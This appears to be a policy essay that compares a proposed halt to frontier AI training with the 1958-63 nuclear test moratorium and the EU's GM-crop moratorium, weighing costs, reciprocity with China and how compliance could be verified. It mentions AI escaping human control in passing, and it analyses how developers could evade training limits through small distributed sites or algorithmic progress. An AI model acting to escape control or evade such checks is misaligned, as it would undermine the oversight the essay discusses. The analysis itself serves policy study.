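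Eisenhower chose to stop all tests in 1958, but the 1963 treaty followed the commission's plan. By then the two sides had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, so the alternative was probably no treaty. Because the treaty still allowed underground tests, it gave up little enough for the Joint Chiefs to accept it, although they had argued that April for testing "in all environments".

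It also defeated the purpose the State Department had cared about. After the treaty, the United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union about 500, roughly twice as many as each had done before it. The results included warheads small enough for one missile to carry several, which made the arms race of the 1970s more dangerous. The treaty gave parents who wanted strontium-90 out of their children's milk what they had asked for, but it didn't stop the development of new weapons, as campaigners had hoped it would.

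### What Europe gave up

Europeans gave up very little under the EU GM moratorium, partly because the crops offered them little. If soya accounts for 2 pence of the price of a £1 pie, and GM soya is 5 percent cheaper than ordinary soya, the shopper saves a tenth of a penny. Ordinary soya and maize were on sale throughout. European farmers could have used insect-resistant maize in some regions, but the EU didn't need larger harvests. From 2000 it required its bigger grain farmers to leave 10 percent of their arable land idle to hold down surpluses.

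The halt still permitted uses of GM technology that were worth far more than those it stopped. Europe's pigs and chickens depended on imported soya, much of it from the GM variety that the Union had approved in 1996. Banning it would have raised the price of meat, and none of the five blocking governments made the Union ban it. Medical biotechnology went on under separate rules, so a diabetic could object to GM food without having to give up a medicine. In June 2000, in the middle of the moratorium, the Union licensed a new long-acting insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

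Most of the losses fell outside Europe. The United States lost around $270 million a year when its maize exports to the EU collapsed. That was 5 or 6 percent of its maize export earnings, and farmers could sell some of the grain elsewhere. The EU kept importing American soya, worth about $1 billion a year.

Seed firms lost more expected business than existing business, since farmers elsewhere kept buying GM seed. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, largely because North American growers feared that foreign customers would refuse their harvest. Europe lost some research the same year, when Syngenta, a Swiss company, moved its crop biotechnology work from England to North Carolina. But the five blocking governments bore almost none of these losses, and affected growers abroad, such as maize farmers in Kansas, could not vote in countries like Italy.

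### What a halt to AI training would cost

A halt to frontier AI training would be more expensive, and the United States would bear much of the cost itself.

OpenAI took in $10 billion from existing models in the third quarter of 2026, and a halt to training would not take that income away. Its costs were about twice its revenue, partly because developing new models is expensive. A halt would reduce those costs, so on paper the company might be closer to a profit without new models.

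But investors have paid for growth. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Much of that money was a bet on models that nobody has trained yet. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers and equipment for AI. Data centers built for training can run existing models instead, but some of the planned ones would no longer be worth building. Chip makers, builders and electricity suppliers would lose orders, and towns would lose the jobs and taxes they expected.

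The benefits to science and medicine are harder to estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he went into AI because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. Cancer, for example, kills about 10 million people a year. If a new model led to treatments that prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 100,000 more deaths.

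Nobody knows whether the next model would do that. Even if better AI shortened the laboratory work, new drugs would still need years of trials in patients. Much scientific AI also falls well below the thresholds that campaigners propose. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and helped to win its makers a Nobel Prize, used a few thousand times fewer operations in training than the 10²⁵ in the Sanders–Casar bill, so biologists could go on building systems like it. Leaving such systems unrestricted is the closest AI equivalent to the European exception for medicines, but it would not cover general models that write code, read papers and plan experiments.

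The state's main loss would be military. The armed forces could keep their current models but would lose later ones that might be better at analysing intelligence, or at finding flaws in software before an enemy did. Amodei argues that well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. The loss would be much larger if China kept training, which is the main reason he gives for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

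A total for these losses would mean little, because it would depend almost entirely on what the next models turned out to do. Someone who expects them to cure diseases will estimate a very high V, while someone who expects developers to lose control of them may think that stopping would be a net gain. Eisenhower faced the same difficulty until Killian's committee gave him an estimate that did not come from the weapons laboratories. AI companies know most about what another training run would add, and they have billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

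### Keeping the models that exist

People who want a halt usually reply that everyone would keep the AI they have. A hospital could go on using a chatbot to draft letters, and many businesses have barely begun to use what is already on sale.

A pause could improve the service that users of existing models get. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers. Chips now used to train new models would run existing ones instead, so prices might fall and users might wait less.

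A company at the frontier can charge more because its newest model is better than the others. If a moratorium stopped the frontier but let followers keep training, they would catch up, and the leaders would have to compete on price. The lower prices would benefit users at developers' expense. If the moratorium covered everyone, a developer a few months behind would lose its chance to catch up.

The reply also holds for only some of the current demands. The civil society call covers deployment and sale, so it would remove most of what makes a training halt tolerable. The GM equivalent would have been the European ministers demanding an end to soya imports and GM insulin as well as to new approvals.

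### AI's underground tests

A moratorium on frontier AI training would still allow any work it didn't expressly forbid. The closest counterpart to underground nuclear testing is research on algorithms, the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computing. Researchers can do much of it in small experiments inside existing data centers, out of public view.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a limit that would leave this outlet open. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers agree on a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The limit would apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting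 text. Until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, nobody would pretrain a model that predicted text better than the limit allowed.

Under a simple version of this limit, companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them in large training runs. This unused progress is called an overhang. If a government lifted the limit, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without the limit. Nuclear weapons had an overhang too. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it set off 59 bombs in little more than two months, including the most powerful ever detonated.

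Post-training, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, is a bigger problem. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. That AI could probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit. Leaving post-training unrestricted would defeat the purpose of the limit for anyone who fears losing control of AI, just as allowing underground tests defeated the purpose of the nuclear test ban for people who wanted to stop new weapons.

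They still think the limit would be worth having. It would slow development at first, and the overhang would make it harmful overall only if faster progress later outweighed the time gained. A government could also lift the limit gradually, or keep it.

Wider use of current models is a safer outlet, except in AI research. Using a model to draft letters for a hospital doesn't bring more powerful AI closer, but using one to run experiments for an AI company does. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Customers could have it immediately. This would keep most of what the public and the developers value while restricting the use that contributes most to building the next model, though someone would have to check how each company's staff used the newest model.

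Killian's reply to Herter applies here too. Campaigners who mainly object to new data centers and their electricity bills lose little by letting algorithm research continue. But if they want to prevent AI that nobody can control, they need to check whether each exemption that makes a halt easier to accept could allow such AI to be built.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's delay is a small example of what a company gives up by stopping and what stopping achieves. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the model's files better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such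 as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its current models. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

He called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved them, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks, but the shares would hardly have risen so much if investors had considered the delay ruinous.

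A developer may give up less by stopping than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the company's schedule. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had made other sacrifices besides the delay, including moving researchers to safety work.

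The effect on dangerous capabilities is smaller still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a median delay of only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The project's members want a much longer pause, so they have some reason to find a voluntary delay inadequate, but the estimate is less strange than it first appears.

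The delay stops one large run, while the company's other research goes on. Staff keep testing algorithms, improving existing models through post-training and using those models to write code. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November. The only progress lost is the part that needed the new model, and a simplified formula shows how little that might be:

days lost = length of the delay × share of progress that needed the delayed run

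If 6 percent of the company's progress during those weeks would have depended on the new run, the company loses about 2.5 days of progress from a 42-day delay (42 × 0.06). The project's own model is far more detailed, and 6 percent is the share that fits its result. If all progress had depended on the run, the company would have lost the full 42 days.

So Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks matters to a company that wants to release its next model before a rival, but it has much less effect on when someone develops dangerous AI, because most of the work toward it continues.

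Repeated restrictions on how companies use new models would do more. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median estimates compare the measures:

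| Measure | Postponement |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for AI able to do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their explanation is similar to the one for the six-week delay: while a new AI model is held back, research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

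Stopping the experiments as well as the large training runs would gain much more time, but developers would also give up much more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Most of that went on research and development, and only a minority of the research spending went on the final training runs of released models. A moratorium that covered only those runs would let most of the research continue, much as the 1963 treaty let the weapons laboratories keep working.

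## Whether rivals stop too, and how anyone can check

A company that suspends training gives up the model it would have built, and if its competitors keep going, it may also lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. Governments similarly worry about falling behind if they stop developing a weapon and their rivals don't. Reciprocity means that a rival halts too, whether it offers to do so first or does so in return. Verification is how each side can tell whether the other has stopped.

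Verification makes reciprocity easier. A government is less likely to cheat if it expects its rival to notice, so each side can raise its estimate of r, the chance that the other will stop. Verification also limits D, the extra loss from stopping alone. A government that would discover a breach within three months can lose only about three months of progress before it starts again, but it might fall years behind if it could never discover the breach.

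The second effect alone can be enough to make an actor stop. In the earlier example, an actor with V = 10, A = 6, D = 8 and C = 6 saw a 25 percent chance of its rival stopping. It carried on because stopping had an expected loss of 10. If early detection cuts D from 8 to 2, that loss falls to 10 − 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5. This is less than 6, so the actor stops, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

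### Why Europe could stop alone

The EU GM moratorium needed neither reciprocity nor verification, because it governed Europe's own market and D was close to zero. GM soya grown in Iowa did not endanger anyone in France, so France did not need American farmers to stop too. European inspectors did test food for modified DNA, but only to enforce Europe's own labelling rules. The American complaint to the WTO put pressure on Europe to restart approvals, which is a different problem from a rival pulling ahead.

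Some AI restrictions could work in the same way. A country that bans chatbot companions for children protects its own children whatever its neighbours do. But halting training at home doesn't protect a country from an AI that escapes human control, since a dangerous model trained abroad could reach its computers over the internet. It also doesn't protect the country from a foreign army with better AI. On this condition, nuclear testing is a much better guide than GM crops to a moratorium on frontier AI training.

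### The moves of 1958

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It said it would consider itself free to resume if they continued.

The announcement put the Americans in a difficult position because they were about to begin the Hardtack series, with 35 explosions planned in the Pacific. Cancelling it would mean losing data that their laboratories had spent years preparing to collect, but going ahead would mean that, for the first time, the United States was testing while the Soviet Union was not. Campaigners had already turned the public against tests.

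Eisenhower neither matched the halt nor rejected it. He proposed that scientists from both sides first find out whether anyone could detect a secret test, and Khrushchev agreed. The experts who met in Geneva that summer studied four main methods:

- Aircraft and ground stations collect air and look for radioactive debris.
- Pressure gauges pick up the very low sound wave from an explosion, which can travel thousands of kilometres.
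- Radio receivers record the burst of electromagnetic energy.
- Seismographs record the tremor in the ground.

An explosion in the air gives off all of the first three. One deep underground produces little except tremors, which earthquakes also cause.

The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. Designing a weapon usually takes several tests, so a cheat would have to escape detection repeatedly. If each of three secret tests independently had a 10 percent chance of escaping detection, all three would escape only once in a thousand attempts.

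Burr and Montford point out that the report did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor justified a visit. But it was encouraging enough that Eisenhower offered the next day to halt testing for a year from the start of negotiations, with possible renewal a year at a time. He had accepted in April that the political damage from testing outweighed the military gain, so the report probably did not change his mind, but he could use it to answer officials who said that Moscow would cheat.

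The halt nearly failed in its first week. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened and the United States and Britain had stopped testing. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that he would hold off for the time being. No further Soviet tests followed. If the United States had insisted on strict reciprocity and tested immediately in reply, the moratorium would have ended almost as soon as it began.

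The test moratorium began with evidence that verification was possible, but nobody ever built the 170 posts in the agreed system. For almost three years, each side relied on its own instruments, which could miss small underground explosions. From January 1960, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran nuclear safety experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, too little for any network to detect.

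### The collapse of 1961

The Geneva negotiations, which were meant to turn the halt into a permanent ban, stalled over inspection. The Soviet negotiators wanted control posts staffed mainly by the host country and a veto over visits to their territory. They later dropped the demand for a veto, but by then new American data suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes. According to Burr and Montford, the data turned out to be wrong.

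Opponents of a ban also worked out how a country could evade it. The physicist Albert Latter calculated in 1959 that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could muffle the tremor about 300-fold, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton one. An experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 found that the real figure was about 70, but by then the calculation had already influenced the debate.

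In the spring of 1960 the two sides agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend separately while they improved detection. They left the number of inspections and the length of that suspension to a summit in Paris. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and the summit broke down.

France had meanwhile begun testing in the Sahara and set off four bombs between February 1960 and April 1961. Because France was a NATO ally of the United States, Moscow could argue that the West was still testing while the Soviet Union held back. In May 1961 Moscow warned that the French tests might force it to resume. The tests are a weak explanation for the Soviet decision to resume, however, because four small explosions hardly changed the military balance and the Soviet Union had kept observing the halt for 18 months after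 the first one.

The crisis over Berlin explains the timing better. Khrushchev was trying to push the Western powers out of the city and wanted to look strong, and his military wanted new tests anyway. On 10 July 1961, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, he told his weapons scientists to prepare for a series of tests. Andrei Sakharov, one of the scientists, objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The government announced the tests at the end of August and carried out the first on 1 September.

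Khrushchev ended the moratorium openly rather than with a secret test, so a full network of control posts would only have confirmed what he had announced. Verification can show a government that its rival has stopped, but can't prevent the rival from resuming. The Geneva scheme was also designed to detect only explosions, not preparations for them. That gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months, since Kennedy did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring.

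### Why the 1963 treaty was partial

After 1961 the Americans and Soviets argued mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans at first wanted 20 on Soviet territory, enough to sample about a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. That implies roughly 100 such tremors a year. The Soviets usually offered three, and for a time in 1961 and 1962 they offered none.

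If inspectors visited tremors at random, the chance of catching at least one of several secret tests would be

chance = 1 − (1 − share inspected)ⁿ

where n is the number of tests. With 20 visits and five secret tests it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With three visits it is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 percent. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, so both figures are probably too low, but the gap shows why the haggling was about more than pride.

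The Americans gradually lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state after Dulles, had argued that even an imperfect system would deter cheating, because a government would not want to risk getting caught. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, thought a treaty with some undetected tests was less risky than a world in which everyone tested. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on ironclad verification.

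Khrushchev had a different reason to refuse inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He described the Western scientists' inspection plans to the British ambassador as a way to bring spies into his country. Weakness can make a government both want a halt and resist inspection.

The two sides broke the deadlock by banning only the tests that each could already detect from outside the other's territory. Debris from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where the other side's aircraft can collect it, so a ban on those tests needed no on-site inspections. The United States had proposed such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had turned it down each time. In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy called for a new effort and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere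 as long as others did not. This was an opening move like the Soviet one of 1958, and the leaders also exchanged secret letters. After almost five years of failing to agree on a complete ban, negotiators set underground tests aside and agreed on a text in Moscow in less than two weeks.

Kennedy hoped the treaty would also restrain China, and he had his envoy sound Khrushchev out on joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond. The treaty bound the three powers that signed it in Moscow, but it did not bind China, the country Kennedy was most worried about. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

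### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not publicly discussed stopping. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold further rounds, with the next in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose.

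The Chinese side hoped to settle such questions in talks with the United States in November. A person involved in the negotiations described the possible agenda in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two countries would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. China also wanted other countries to play a larger part in the discussion.

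November produced much less. On the 10th Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said technical-level conversations had taken place but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more hopeful and expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to lead to shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

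Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced one agreement on AI, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no slowdown, and neither it nor Bessent's remarks mention a session of the dialogue or a working alert channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next round as due that month.

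More important for a moratorium, the column's author, Gilad Abiri, points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should therefore be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow had the same limit. It helped leaders avoid misunderstandings, but neither side could use it to check whether the other was testing bombs.

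Two other events that week made even this modest agenda harder to pursue. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

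Scientists at the 1958 Geneva conference answered a narrow technical question with numbers in under two months. The US-China record on AI contains nothing similar. American and Chinese officials have yet to agree on what counts as an incident, and neither government has asked experts from both sides to work out whether a secret training run could be detected.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

China has given its view of one American plan for slowing AI progress, which Anthropic's chief executive set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays. The plan has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how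 hard it would be to verify compliance. Amodei also asked Washington not to let China buy powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop chip smuggling and remote access to chips.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also reports objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but proposed to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

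These objections concern the chip controls and Amodei's motives. They don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer for both countries to stop on the same terms, which no American government has made. The Soviet Union's record suggests not reading too much into a refusal. Moscow rejected the Open Skies plan in 1955 because it saw aerial inspection without disarmament as spying, but it stopped nuclear testing less than three years later.

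Export controls alone do not rule out a deal either. The United States and its allies kept an embargo on strategic goods against the Soviet bloc throughout the test moratorium and the treaty negotiations. But that embargo was already ten years old, and Washington did not present it as part of a plan for a test ban. Amodei's plan combines export controls with a slowdown, which makes it easy for Beijing to describe the slowdown as another way to keep China behind.

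### What an American lead changes

The American lead over China is large, at least in computing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American one's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

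A run that takes 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 430 days at Horinger (30 ÷ 0.07). This overstates China's disadvantage, because a Chinese developer could combine several sites or rent chips abroad, and good algorithms can make up for some missing hardware. The comparison also covers only two buildings, so it is not an exact measure of the gap between the two countries' total computing power.

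A lead of this kind lets the United States stop first at less risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, American developers would still be ahead after a three-month halt, even if China ignored it. Eisenhower's offer to stop testing for one year rested on similar logic, since American warheads were ahead in most respects and he could withdraw the offer if Moscow did not follow.

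The estimate dates from late 2025, and a lost month probably matters more now. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The same lead makes it harder to get China to stop too. In a mutual halt, China would have to accept second place while American export controls kept it from catching up in hardware. Khrushchev was also behind in 1958, but Sputnik had won him great prestige, and a halt to tests left him free to build as many bombs as he liked. If inspectors might find that China had fewer working chips than its rivals supposed, it would also have the same reason Khrushchev had to keep them out.

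Officials in Washington mostly treat the US lead as a reason not to stop. Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and concludes that the United States should stay in front. If he is right about the gap, a short halt would be relatively safe. If the gap is only a few months, stopping alone would be riskier, but a deal would be more attractive to both sides. Officials who say both that the United States is winning and that the threat from China means it can never pause are relying on two different estimates of the gap.

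### Whether to pause before there is a deal

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are too great to give up, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants pacing, in which companies keep training but spend longer making each model safe, along with firm chip controls. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

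The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause to buy time for a deal. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, and the thing they are supposed to prevent may happen first. Negotiators began work on a test ban in October 1958, and the three governments stopped testing within days. Without that halt, testing would have continued throughout the talks. But the pause ended after 34 months, and the negotiators still had no treaty.

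Others hold that China would not stop, or would only pretend to. Trump takes roughly this view. Rubio said, more mildly, that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest. Most governments do, and a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would have a selfish reason to stop. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, but he has not publicly called for a halt. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had been asking for a joint halt to nuclear tests before it stopped its own.

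So the value of r for China is unknown, and people on each side of the argument assume a value based on their general view of Beijing. One way to find out would be for the United States to offer to stop its largest training runs for three months, and to keep them stopped if China stopped its own and each side could check. If China refused, American developers would lose a few months, but American officials would know more than they do now. Amodei's objection would still apply to any longer pause, and a president would have to persuade companies that compete with each other as well as with China to accept the delay.

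Those companies also have a reciprocity problem among themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination among them are legally difficult and would need government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. His embedded evaluators could help American companies verify that their rivals had stopped. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a training run had stopped and report it without giving one company's secrets to another. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators on these terms, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside some banks. The White House accord advocated similar steps but gave no one the power to enforce them. Nobody has proposed putting American evaluators inside DeepSeek or Chinese evaluators inside OpenAI.

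### Counting the chips

Frontier training is easier to find than most secret activities, because it needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* builds its verification on this. Its limits apply to the number of operations in a training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the limits translate into hardware like this:

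| Size of training run | Rule | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval | About 3 |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | About 3 to 320 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 320 |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that impressed the industry in early 2025, whose training used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

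Verification would happen in stages. Governments would first locate existing chips, using suppliers' records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips as they left the factories. Anyone with more than 16 H100-type chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors on site would check whether the chips were training a new model or only running existing ones, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do this instead. The United States and China could each check independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors or an international body.

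The cap of 16 chips seems well chosen, because that many chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. They could, however, reach the monitored level in 18 days.

Large sites would be hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 such chips draws roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and satellites can detect the building, its power lines and the heat it gives off. A training run also stays in one place for weeks, whereas instruments must record a nuclear explosion as it happens.

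Satellites and power meters cannot show what the chips are doing. From outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, just as an underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Telling them apart requires someone to go in and look, and that requirement defeated the complete test ban. The obstacle could be worse for AI. An inspector at a Soviet test site might have learned something about bombs, but an inspector or a device inside a data center might give a rival the means to copy the model. The drafters accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

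Chip controls that hold down the number of chips China has also make that number harder to know. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may still sell it, because it is trying to build its own supply. Outsiders can track chips made in Taiwan and sold by an American company far more easily than chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

### Training that leaves little trace

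Sites quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. A set of 320 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three months. The chips would draw about half a megawatt, no more than a few hundred homes use, and would fit in an ordinary office building.

A developer might also spread a run over many places. Twenty sites with 16 chips each would provide the 320 chips, and each site would stay within the cap. This is slower, because the machines must keep exchanging results over the internet, but it is possible. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² operations. That is six times the level at which the draft agreement would require approval, and about a seventeenth of the level it would prohibit.

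Set beside the detection figures of 1958, the possibilities look like this:

| Activity | What outsiders could notice | How good the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the air | Debris, sound, radio signal | Reliable down to 1 kiloton |
| Underground nuclear test | A tremor | 90 percent detected down to 5 kilotons, but easy to confuse with an earthquake |
| Training on 100,000 chips | Building, power use, chip purchases | Site easy to find; its use needs inspection |
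| Training on 320 chips in one place | Chip purchases, some power use | Weak without good sales records |
| Training spread over many small sites | Chip purchases, internet traffic | Weaker still |
| A better algorithm | Nothing physical | Depends on interviews and whistleblowers |

Scientists from both sides had signed the figures in the entries for nuclear tests. No American and Chinese experts have signed comparable figures for AI, so a president considering a halt today would have to rely on estimates from his own agencies or from the companies.

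Better algorithms are the most serious gap, because they weaken every limit that counts operations. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a run at the limit after t months would be worth

10²⁴ × 2^(t/8)

of today's operations. It would reach the equivalent of 10²⁵ after about 27 months, without anyone breaking the rule. The drafters see the problem and would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. They would enforce this through legal prohibitions, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which might work in a company with hundreds of staff. It would be much harder to enforce against a few people with a good idea and a small computer, or in a country where reporting the government to foreigners is a crime.

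If American and Chinese negotiators followed the example of the 1963 test ban, they would restrict what they could check with the fewest visits. The deal would probably cover the largest training runs, in the largest data centers, and leave out smaller runs and research on algorithms. It could be worth having, since it would slow the most expensive projects and give both governments practice in checking on each other. But they would have to lower the limit every year or two to keep the same effect, and each reduction would bring in smaller sites that are harder to find.
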